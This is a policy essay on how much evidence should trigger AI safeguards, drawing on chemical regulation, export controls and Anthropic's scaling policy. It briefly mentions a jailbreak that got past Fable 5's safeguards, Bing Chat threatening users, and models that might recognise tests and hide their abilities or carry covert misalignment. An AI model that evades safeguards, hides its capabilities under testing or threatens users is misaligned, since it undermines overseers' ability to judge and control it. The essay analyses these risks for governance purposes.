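False alarms also accumulate. A regulator who withholds every model with a 5.6% chance of causing the harm will, on average, withhold 17 harmless models for each harmful one. In the example, those 18 decisions cost $90 billion and avert $90 billion in expected harm, so the regulator breaks even. But the public would see 17 companies lose money over disasters that never happened, and could not see the one the regulator prevented. Political support could run out well before the policy had paid for itself.

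A company that counts only its own losses may get a very different answer from a government. If it would bear only 1% of the loss, its break-even probability for the filter is about 17% instead of 0.17%, and it would never withhold the model just to avoid its share of the loss. Even a careful company with accurate estimates may therefore choose weaker safeguards than the public would want.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

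In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Several members of Congress from California also cited weak evidence when they opposed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kinds of rules until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

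The main reply is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which argues that a high standard of evidence can keep regulators from ever getting that evidence. Existing research is a skewed sample of the dangers, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also learn most about harms that are easy to measure, and a good safety record can mislead them. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues think this record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings.

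The law can discourage companies from investigating their own products. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they discover, because an opponent may use the documents in court, so a company that investigates thoroughly may be in a worse legal position than one that doesn't look. If every company must record its risk assessments, the advantage of not looking mostly disappears, and courts can compare a careless developer's records with those of its competitors.

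Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rules differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process objectives, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of them fully in place, and the United States and the United Kingdom had one each.

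Two objections are that these duties would burden developers and would lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer the first by noting that the largest developers had already promised to do much of this work. They answer the second by arguing that if the resulting information persuaded a government to go further, evidence would have shaped policy, as their opponents say they want. The answer about regulation is good, but the one about cost is less convincing because smaller developers made no such promises, and a serious independent assessment involves much more than paperwork, as the cost of the novice laboratory trial showed.

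### How far the formula settles it

Under this formula, both sides can be right about different measures. A "highly committal" policy is burdensome and hard to reverse, so its break-even probability is high. Registering a model imposes very little burden, so much weaker evidence of danger can justify it.

But the formula also leaves out the main benefit of process rules, which is better decisions later. A duty to report test results doesn't avert any loss directly, so *r* is zero and the formula would not justify the duty at any probability of harm. The benefit to later decisions requires a separate calculation.

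In the earlier example, withholding the model would cost $5 billion, and we now assume that no other safeguard is available. Experts think the chance of harm is either 1% or 10%, and consider the two equally likely. The average is 5.5%, just below the break-even point, so without more information the regulator should allow the release. If a conclusive study showed that the true figure was 10%, withholding the model would avert an expected $9 billion in harm at a cost of $5 billion, a net gain of $4 billion. If the study showed 1%, the regulator would still allow the release. The study would have a 50% chance of producing the $4 billion gain, so it would be worth up to $2 billion.

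No real study would settle the matter completely, and the release might have to wait for the results. Still, even a large trial would cost so much less than $2 billion that the comparison supports Casper and colleagues' main claim. Evidence is most valuable when the experts' estimates fall on both sides of a break-even point, and it has no value for this decision if no plausible result would change what the regulator does.

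The calculation also suggests sorting rules by how burdensome they are instead of by whether they are substantive or procedural. A simple content filter is a substantive safeguard, but it can impose so little burden that weak evidence is enough to justify it. A procedural rule requiring a year-long trial before every release would work much like a ban.

Once cost is separated out, the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for registration, testing and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in these and that some of its members did not disclose industry ties. The remaining dispute is partly about whether these duties should be compulsory and, at a deeper level, about probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue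 that estimates of the risk from human-level AI aren't meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. If they are right, the formula can't justify either requiring an expensive safeguard against that risk or going without one, so the outcome depends on who has to produce the evidence.

### An illustrative ladder

The table below lists the duties for each evidence category when a capability could cause very severe harm. Each row also includes the duties in the rows above it. No government uses this scheme.

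| Evidence category | Duties added |
|---|---|
| Not classifiable, after thorough testing | Report serious incidents, and test again after any major change to the model |
| Not classifiable, with little testing | Register the model, test it with its safeguards removed, and give the results to the regulator |
| Possible | Add basic filters, monitor for misuse, and let independent testers examine the model |
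| Probable | Give the most dangerous functions only to vetted users, and protect the model against theft |
| Known | Allow general access only if independent testers have tried hard to get past the safeguards and failed |

Developers have more duties for a model that nobody has tested than for one that skilled testers have examined thoroughly. Otherwise, they could avoid duties by avoiding tests. The duties at this level cost little and mostly produce evidence, so they can apply without any sign of danger.

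The step to "probable" is the largest, because restricting access means the developer loses customers and legitimate users lose a useful tool. At "known", the developer can still release the model if its safeguards work. A complete ban would need evidence about the risk as well as the capability, as the example with rare materials shows.

The ladder would need at least two adjustments. Duties should be lighter for less severe harms, since *L* is smaller. The evidence that AI can write text for scams is strong, but few people would withhold a model for that reason. Duties should also be heavier for open-weight models, since developers can't recall them. A simple rule would be to treat a planned open-weight release as if the evidence were one category stronger.

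GPT-6 Astra shows how the ladder would work. Its ability to find and exploit undiscovered software flaws was "known" under the illustrative rule, so general access would depend on safeguards that outsiders had tested. OpenAI did something close to this when it first gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group. Astra's ability to help novices make a biological weapon was only "possible", so the ladder would require filters, monitoring and outside tests. OpenAI was stricter and applied the safeguards for its High level, which the formula can easily justify if they impose little burden.

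### What triggers duties under current law

Most existing AI laws apply to models trained with more than a certain number of calculations, whether or not there is evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act | A presumption of serious risk above 10²⁵ training calculations | Assess four kinds of risk, set risk tiers, keep risk acceptable, report to the EU's AI Office |
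| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with the fullest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, with most incident reports due within 72 hours |
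| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | A model's score on a classified test of cyber capabilities | None, but developers may give the government early access |

Casper and colleagues accept that size is a poor measure of danger but defend size thresholds for process rules, because a mistake only means that a company does more paperwork than lawmakers intended. They would want a government to weigh the benefits and drawbacks carefully before using such a threshold to restrict a release.

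The state laws mostly stay within that limit, matching the ladder's lower steps, where duties produce information and need no proof of danger. California requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has a catastrophic capability and what it will do then, but the state doesn't set the standard. New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have prohibited releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature later dropped that prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

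The EU code comes closest to a full ladder of safeguards. Signatories must define risk tiers, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and hold back or restrict any model with unacceptable risks. They must also include a safety margin for uncertainty, so weaker evidence of safety should lead to more caution. But each company defines its own tiers, so two companies could respond differently to the same test results.

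### The American framework of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Unlike the state laws, it covers models based on what they can do. It directed agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

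A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from that release, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

A capability test is a better trigger than size, but this one covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon would not qualify under it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adds that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

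Outsiders also can't check the standard. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. This would be a modest improvement and would reveal no secrets, but the centres the paper names already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

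The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, the public still did not know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

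Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. These reasons don't justify keeping secret how strong the government requires the evidence to be, or the consequences of meeting the threshold. IARC, for comparison, publishes its whole rule for combining evidence.

### The Commerce Department's action

Ten days after the order, the government took a much stronger measure. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department with instructions to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5, a toned-down version for the public. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

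Commerce used export control law, which mainly governs the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time a government had enforced such controls on access to an AI model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs.

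The published letter gave little information about the evidence. It cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, but Commerce restricted all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also questions whether letting someone query a model counts as an export.

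The two sides gave conflicting accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

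Even the cause of the action is in doubt. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reported a rival explanation, that Anthropic had shared powerful versions of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary published soon after the letter, calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" and says it was not based on any formal testing process.

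Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, rejected that description before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had evaluated the risk of spreading the model, and that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments. He also confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision. His testimony is evidence that the government made an assessment, but outsiders can't judge from it how good the assessment was.

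The jailbreak was evidence about Fable's safeguards more than about its capability. Claude Mythos Preview had already shown how well Anthropic's models could find software flaws, so few people doubted that its successors could too. People disagreed about how easily someone could bypass the safeguards and whether attackers would gain anything they could not get elsewhere.

In the formula, this is mostly a disagreement about *r*, the share of the loss that the restriction would avert. Suppose again that the possible loss is $100 billion and the restriction costs $5 billion. If attackers could get nearly the same help from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable might avert only 5% of the loss. The break-even probability would then be 100%, so the restriction would not be worthwhile unless the harm was certain. If Fable gave attackers a working weapon that no other model could provide, *r* might be 90% and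 the break-even probability 5.6%. An outsider would need to see the same tests run on both companies' models to decide between these cases.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for this kind of evidence on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked what "evidentiary thresholds" Commerce had applied and whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for reversing it. On 3 August the five senators were still asking for the standards, and for a way for companies to present technical evidence and appeal.

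By then Commerce had reversed the decision in two steps. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, although Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to a letter described by the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the power to restore the restrictions.

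These conditions resemble the lower steps of the ladder. Commerce began with the most burdensome measure available and ended with monitoring and reporting duties, which it could have justified on much weaker evidence. Commerce's choice is partly defensible on Sacks's account, which describes the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused a request to act. The restriction also lasted only 18 days, and a government that believes an attack is imminent can't wait for a second team to repeat a test.

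There is little dispute that the government needs some emergency power. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A published ladder of safeguards could include a temporary restriction that requires only limited evidence but expires after a few weeks unless the government shows its evidence to an independent panel. This would let the government act quickly without basing a long ban on an untested claim.

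The action also changed what the voluntary framework means in practice. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and mainly objects to the secrecy and the lack of legal limits.

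The senators argued that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available may choose a Chinese one. That risk adds to *C* in the formula, so an unpredictable government needs stronger evidence than a predictable one to justify the same restriction.

Part of the missing standard may come from industry. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that companies have no shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working on one. A regulator could use that scale to at least distinguish a jailbreak that reveals a few known flaws from one that gives the public a working weapon.

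## Who has to prove what

A ladder of safeguards can set how much evidence each step requires, but a regulator also has to know who must supply the evidence and what happens if it remains inconclusive. Lawyers address these questions separately by dividing the burden of proof into two duties. The first is to produce evidence, which means finding it, paying for it and handing it over. The second is to persuade the decision-maker, and whoever has this duty loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. In most civil lawsuits it falls on the person who sues, so the defendant wins if the judge finds both accounts equally believable.

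A law can require one party to produce the evidence and another to prove the case. For example, it might require a developer to test its model and hand over the results, but require the regulator to show that the model is dangerous. If the results were ambiguous, the developer would have met its obligations and could release the model. If the developer instead had to persuade the regulator that the model was safe, the same results would keep it off the market. Evidence about dangerous capabilities is often ambiguous, so the choice of who has to prove the case could affect more outcomes than the test results do.

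### The American law of 1976

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made the EPA responsible for most of the work of producing evidence about a chemical and proving that it should be restricted. To restrict a chemical already on the market, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", which meant weighing the harm against the cost of acting. It then had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The EPA could order a company to test a chemical, but generally only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people had substantial exposure to it. For many chemicals, the EPA therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require a company to produce more.

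A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA in advance, but didn't have to test the chemical first. It could begin production if the EPA had not found an unreasonable risk by the end of the review period, as McLean (2020) explains in *Three Years After*, a history of the law. A lack of data therefore worked in the company's favour.

### How the asbestos ban fell

Few substances have stronger evidence against them than asbestos, which is in IARC's Group 1. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 the agency issued a ban on almost all asbestos products, in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of about $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

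Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic and causes lung cancer, and they said the challengers formally had to show that the rule was invalid. But Congress had told courts to examine these rules more strictly than most, and the EPA still had to justify its finding of unreasonable risk. Because the law required the EPA to use the least burdensome measure, the judges held that the agency "bears a heavier burden" when it bans a product than when it merely regulates it.

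The EPA had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save, or what they would cost. The judges said it should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, and that it could not "simply skip several rungs". The EPA had also refused to assess the products that would replace asbestos, although some of them contained known carcinogens. The judges worried that brakes made with worse substitutes might cause more deaths on the road.

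Some of the bans looked very expensive. The EPA expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. It had counted only the lives saved by 2000, a period of 13 years, and argued that later benefits would justify the cost. The judges replied that the agency could not leave most of the benefits uncounted and then rely on them.

Much of this is sound advice, as the earlier comparison of a withheld AI model with a filtered one showed. But because the EPA had to make the case for the ban, every unanswered question counted against it. Asbestos can take decades to cause cancer, so most of the ban's benefits would have come after 2000. The judges recognised that a 20-year-old worker would still be at risk long after the EPA's calculation ended, and that the full benefits were therefore unknown. They held this uncertainty against the agency, and most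 asbestos products stayed legal.

The ruling left part of the rule in place, including a ban on products that American companies had already stopped making. Its effect on other chemicals was much larger. According to McLean, the EPA did not issue another final rule controlling an existing chemical under the same section until 2019. In a law review article, Rothschild (2024) describes the Act as "long considered a dead letter" after the asbestos case.

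### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. The EPA must now ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. If the risk is unreasonable, the EPA must regulate the chemical until it no longer is. The EPA can still consider cost when choosing among measures, but it no longer has to choose the least burdensome one, according to a comparison of the two laws by the law firm K&L Gates. The EPA can also order tests more easily.

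The change for new chemicals was larger. The EPA must make a finding before a company can start production. If it finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical. If it has too little information to judge, it must still impose whatever restrictions protection requires. Missing data, which used to help the company, now counts against it. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA still has the burden of persuasion.

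This reversal made the agency's work harder. McLean reports controversy and substantial problems in carrying out the new reviews, which he finds unsurprising. The EPA could previously let a chemical through without documenting a decision. It now has to document one within 90 days, or 180 with an extension, and someone may challenge it in court.

In 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos companies were still importing. The law may change again. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

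### Data before sale in Europe

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007 with the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data. Larger quantities require more data, and from ten tonnes a year the company must also assess how people can use the substance safely.

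Registration requires companies to produce evidence about a substance, but they don't have to persuade anyone that it is safe before they sell it. ECHA's check that the file is complete does not cover the quality of the studies. If the authorities later want to restrict the substance, they have to show that the risk is unacceptable. Companies have to persuade the authorities only about a shorter list of especially worrying substances. To keep using one, a company must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

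Many of the files were poor. Two German agencies, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the Environment Agency, screened files for substances that companies made or imported at more than 1,000 tonnes a year. They reported in 2018 that about a third of the files failed to meet the data requirements on at least one of the points they examined. Many others were too complicated to judge without a closer look. ECHA found important information missing from about 70% of the files it checked in detail, but it picks files that it suspects have gaps, so the share among all files is probably lower.

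One common fault was to use data from a similar substance without showing that the two were similar enough. An AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on tests of last year's model. A completeness check would not reveal this mistake, or show that testers had made little effort to draw out a model's abilities. Companies had also been selling these chemicals for years before the authorities found the gaps.

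REACH still gave European regulators data on more than 20,000 substances, far more than the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 produced. Its record is a reason to pay for proper checks of what companies submit rather than leave the regulator to find the data itself.

The table shows what happens under each arrangement when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Arrangement | Who must produce evidence | Who must persuade | If the evidence is inconclusive |
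|---|---|---|---|
| US, existing chemicals, 1976 law | Mostly the EPA | The EPA | The chemical stays on sale |
| US, new chemicals, 1976 law | Mostly the EPA | The EPA | Production can begin |
| US, new chemicals, since 2016 | Mostly the company | In effect, the company | The EPA imposes restrictions |
| EU, restriction of a substance | The company, through its registration file, and the authorities | The authorities | The substance stays on sale |
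| EU, authorisation of listed substances | The company | The company | The company must stop using it |

### Ruling in and ruling out

A rule-in standard triggers a safeguard once someone has shown that the danger exists, while a rule-out standard triggers it unless someone has shown that the danger is absent. The difference matters most when a test is good but not excellent.

Suppose that experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. They have a test that detects the capability in 70% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the capability. The test would detect it in 14 of them and miss it in 6. Of the 80 harmless models, 72 would pass and 8 would set off a false alarm. So 78 models would get a negative result, and 6 of those 78 would be dangerous:

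0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 7.7%.

A negative result lowers the probability that a model has the dangerous capability from 20% to 7.7%. A positive result raises it to about 64%, because 14 of the 22 models with positive results would have the capability.

Suppose that a rule-in standard requires a 90% chance that the capability exists, and a rule-out standard requires the chance to be below 5%. Neither result from this test would be enough, so whoever had to prove their case would lose whatever the test found. Under the rule-in standard, the developer could release the model without the safeguard even after a positive result, and under the rule-out standard, it would need the safeguard even after a negative one.

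The experts' starting estimate also matters. The table uses the same test with different starting estimates.

| Chance of the capability before the test | After a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 27% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 64% |
| 50% | 25% | 88% |

As models improve, experts will usually begin with a higher estimate, so a negative result that would have cleared an old model may not clear a new one. A developer could respond with a better test. If the test detected 95% of dangerous models instead of 70%, a negative result would reduce a 20% chance to 1.4%. The developer could instead add a second test as good as the original. If the two tests' mistakes were independent, two negative results would reduce the chance to 2.7%. But a model that recognises tests and hides its abilities might get a negative result on both, in which case the second result would add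 almost nothing.

A regulator can set different standards for different safeguards, using rule-out standards for those that impose little burden and rule-in standards for those that impose a lot. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of misuse, the filter was worthwhile if there was at least a 1.7% chance that the model had the capability. A negative result still left a 7.7% chance, so a developer should keep the filter even then. Withholding the model was worthwhile only if the chance was above 56%.

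### Precaution in 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a rule-out standard, which required it to satisfy itself that the danger was absent. It had previously listed specific tests in advance, but version 2.0 of its policy required "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each dangerous threshold, according to the version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

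In May 2025, Anthropic said that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so. It therefore released the model with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included filters for chemical and biological weapons and stronger security against model theft. It ruled out the need for the next level of protection.

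OpenAI made a similar decision in August. It acknowledged in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the reasoning version of GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated the model as High as a precaution, as it had done with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI defines High by what a model can do, which sounds like a rule-in standard, but it applied the label before anyone had shown that the model could do it.

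Both decisions look sensible, since the safeguards were fairly cheap and both companies could still sell their models. They are weaker evidence that the companies would apply a rule-out standard if the safeguard prevented a release. Each company also produced the evidence, judged it and stood to lose money if it decided against itself, whereas under the chemical laws someone else makes the decision.

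### Anthropic's new policy in 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In an update on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, even though its policy required a full safety argument only for models over the threshold.

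Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests don't clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones. The new policy had fewer fixed lists of safeguards and relied more on written arguments about risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. The recommendations are strict. For example, a developer whose model could help novices make biological weapons should make "a strong argument" that its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which gives the developer the duty to persuade.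 But Anthropic no longer promises to meet this standard regardless of what its competitors do.

One argument against pausing alone is that a careful company could fall behind and leave less careful ones to set the pace. This resembles the judges' complaint about asbestos substitutes, that removing one product may lead people to use a worse one. The concern is reasonable, but a company can use it to justify almost any release unless someone checks how much worse its competitors are.

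Anthropic does promise to delay its most capable models in some circumstances. One is when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. Another is when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these circumstances apply. If the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, it has no duty to delay. The old policy also allowed exceptions, but its default was the strict standard.

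In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give a further reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because the declaration could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to think that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it would probably not keep. They also welcomed its regular risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that it still judges most of its own work.

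Any policy that lets a company decide its own case would give it an incentive to deny a danger. Dropping the penalty makes the company more willing to report a danger, but less certain to do anything about it. Having someone outside the company decide could remove much of the temptation to deny dangers while keeping the penalty, although the company would still control much of the evidence.

### Thresholds met by expectation

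Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. The threshold for automating AI research is now met if, among other things, Anthropic observes "or expects" the pace of AI progress to double and it is "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. This standard of evidence is fairly low because the company doesn't have to wait for the doubling to happen.

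Anthropic used this wording in a securities filing on 10 November, where it said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document dated the day before said that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the document covers a single model, while the filing covers the company's overall progress.

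The distinction could affect who checks the evidence. Version 3.4 requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the report's public version omits important information. If no particular model has crossed the threshold, that requirement may not apply.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy had always allowed this. The pause is evidence that a company may be more cautious than its written policy requires, but nobody outside Anthropic could have insisted on it.

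### A biological threshold that is hard to cross

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm. In 2026 the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The company still introduced protections aimed at both thresholds.

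One criticism of this decision is that Anthropic needs much more evidence to say that a model has crossed CB-2 than to say that it hasn't. Testers need evidence that the model could support nearly the whole process of developing a weapon to show that it has crossed the threshold, but they can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one part of the process where the model fails or where nobody knows whether it would succeed. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so testers will nearly always be able to find such a part. The company can therefore keep finding that the model is below the threshold even if it acts in good faith.

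The policy's wording supports this criticism. In version 3.0, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" certain teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May 2026, a model has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could complete the work from design to use without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The new version lowers the required harm to a level comparable to COVID-19. But testers could demonstrate significant help with one hard step, and they now have to show that the model can replace the expert at every step.

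Uncertainty accumulates quickly when a model must handle several parts of a task. The policy mentions four parts of the work: design, checking, formulation and dissemination. Suppose testers are 90% sure that a model can handle each part, and the four judgements are independent. They can be only about 66% sure that it can handle all four (0.9⁴). To be 90% sure of the whole, they would have to be more than 97% sure of each part.

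This doesn't mean that Anthropic should declare the threshold crossed on weak evidence. If it did, people would no longer know what "crossed" meant. The critic suggests adding warning levels below CB-2 based on things testers can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct it. The company would decide in advance which results trigger which protections. After a worrying result, it would then have to justify withholding protections rather than adding them.

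The suggestion is good, though the company would still choose the levels. Anthropic's extra protections for Mythos 5 also make the practical harm smaller than the argument implies. The larger problem is that these protections were voluntary, so a less careful company could use the same kind of threshold and do nothing until testers had evidence for every step.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act avoids some of this difficulty by presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. This means the law treats the model as matching or exceeding the most advanced models until someone shows otherwise. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and the developer has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk.

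The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk, but if the Commission finds its reasons insufficient, the duties remain. Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case for adding a model to the list.

Anyone with the training records can check the number of calculations used to train a model, and a developer can't lower that number by testing the model badly. Casper and colleagues pointed out that misclassifying a model with a size threshold does little damage if it only leads to extra paperwork. If the same threshold led to a ban, the developer would need a fuller chance to reply.

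### Safety cases

If a developer has the duty to persuade, it needs a way to present its argument. Other industries use a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and a regulator decides whether to accept it.

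A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not significantly increase the risk of a biological attack". The developer divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so readers can see which claim has the weakest support. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to help with such an attack, based on tests it failed. If the model has the ability, the developer can argue that filters and monitoring stop people from using it.

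In its chapter on misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument in eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

Uncertainty accumulates in a safety case as it does for CB-2, but here it works against the developer. If a case needed eight independent claims and each was 95% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 66%. Anthropic's position is somewhat better, because some of its claims concern safeguards that would limit the harm if an earlier claim was wrong.

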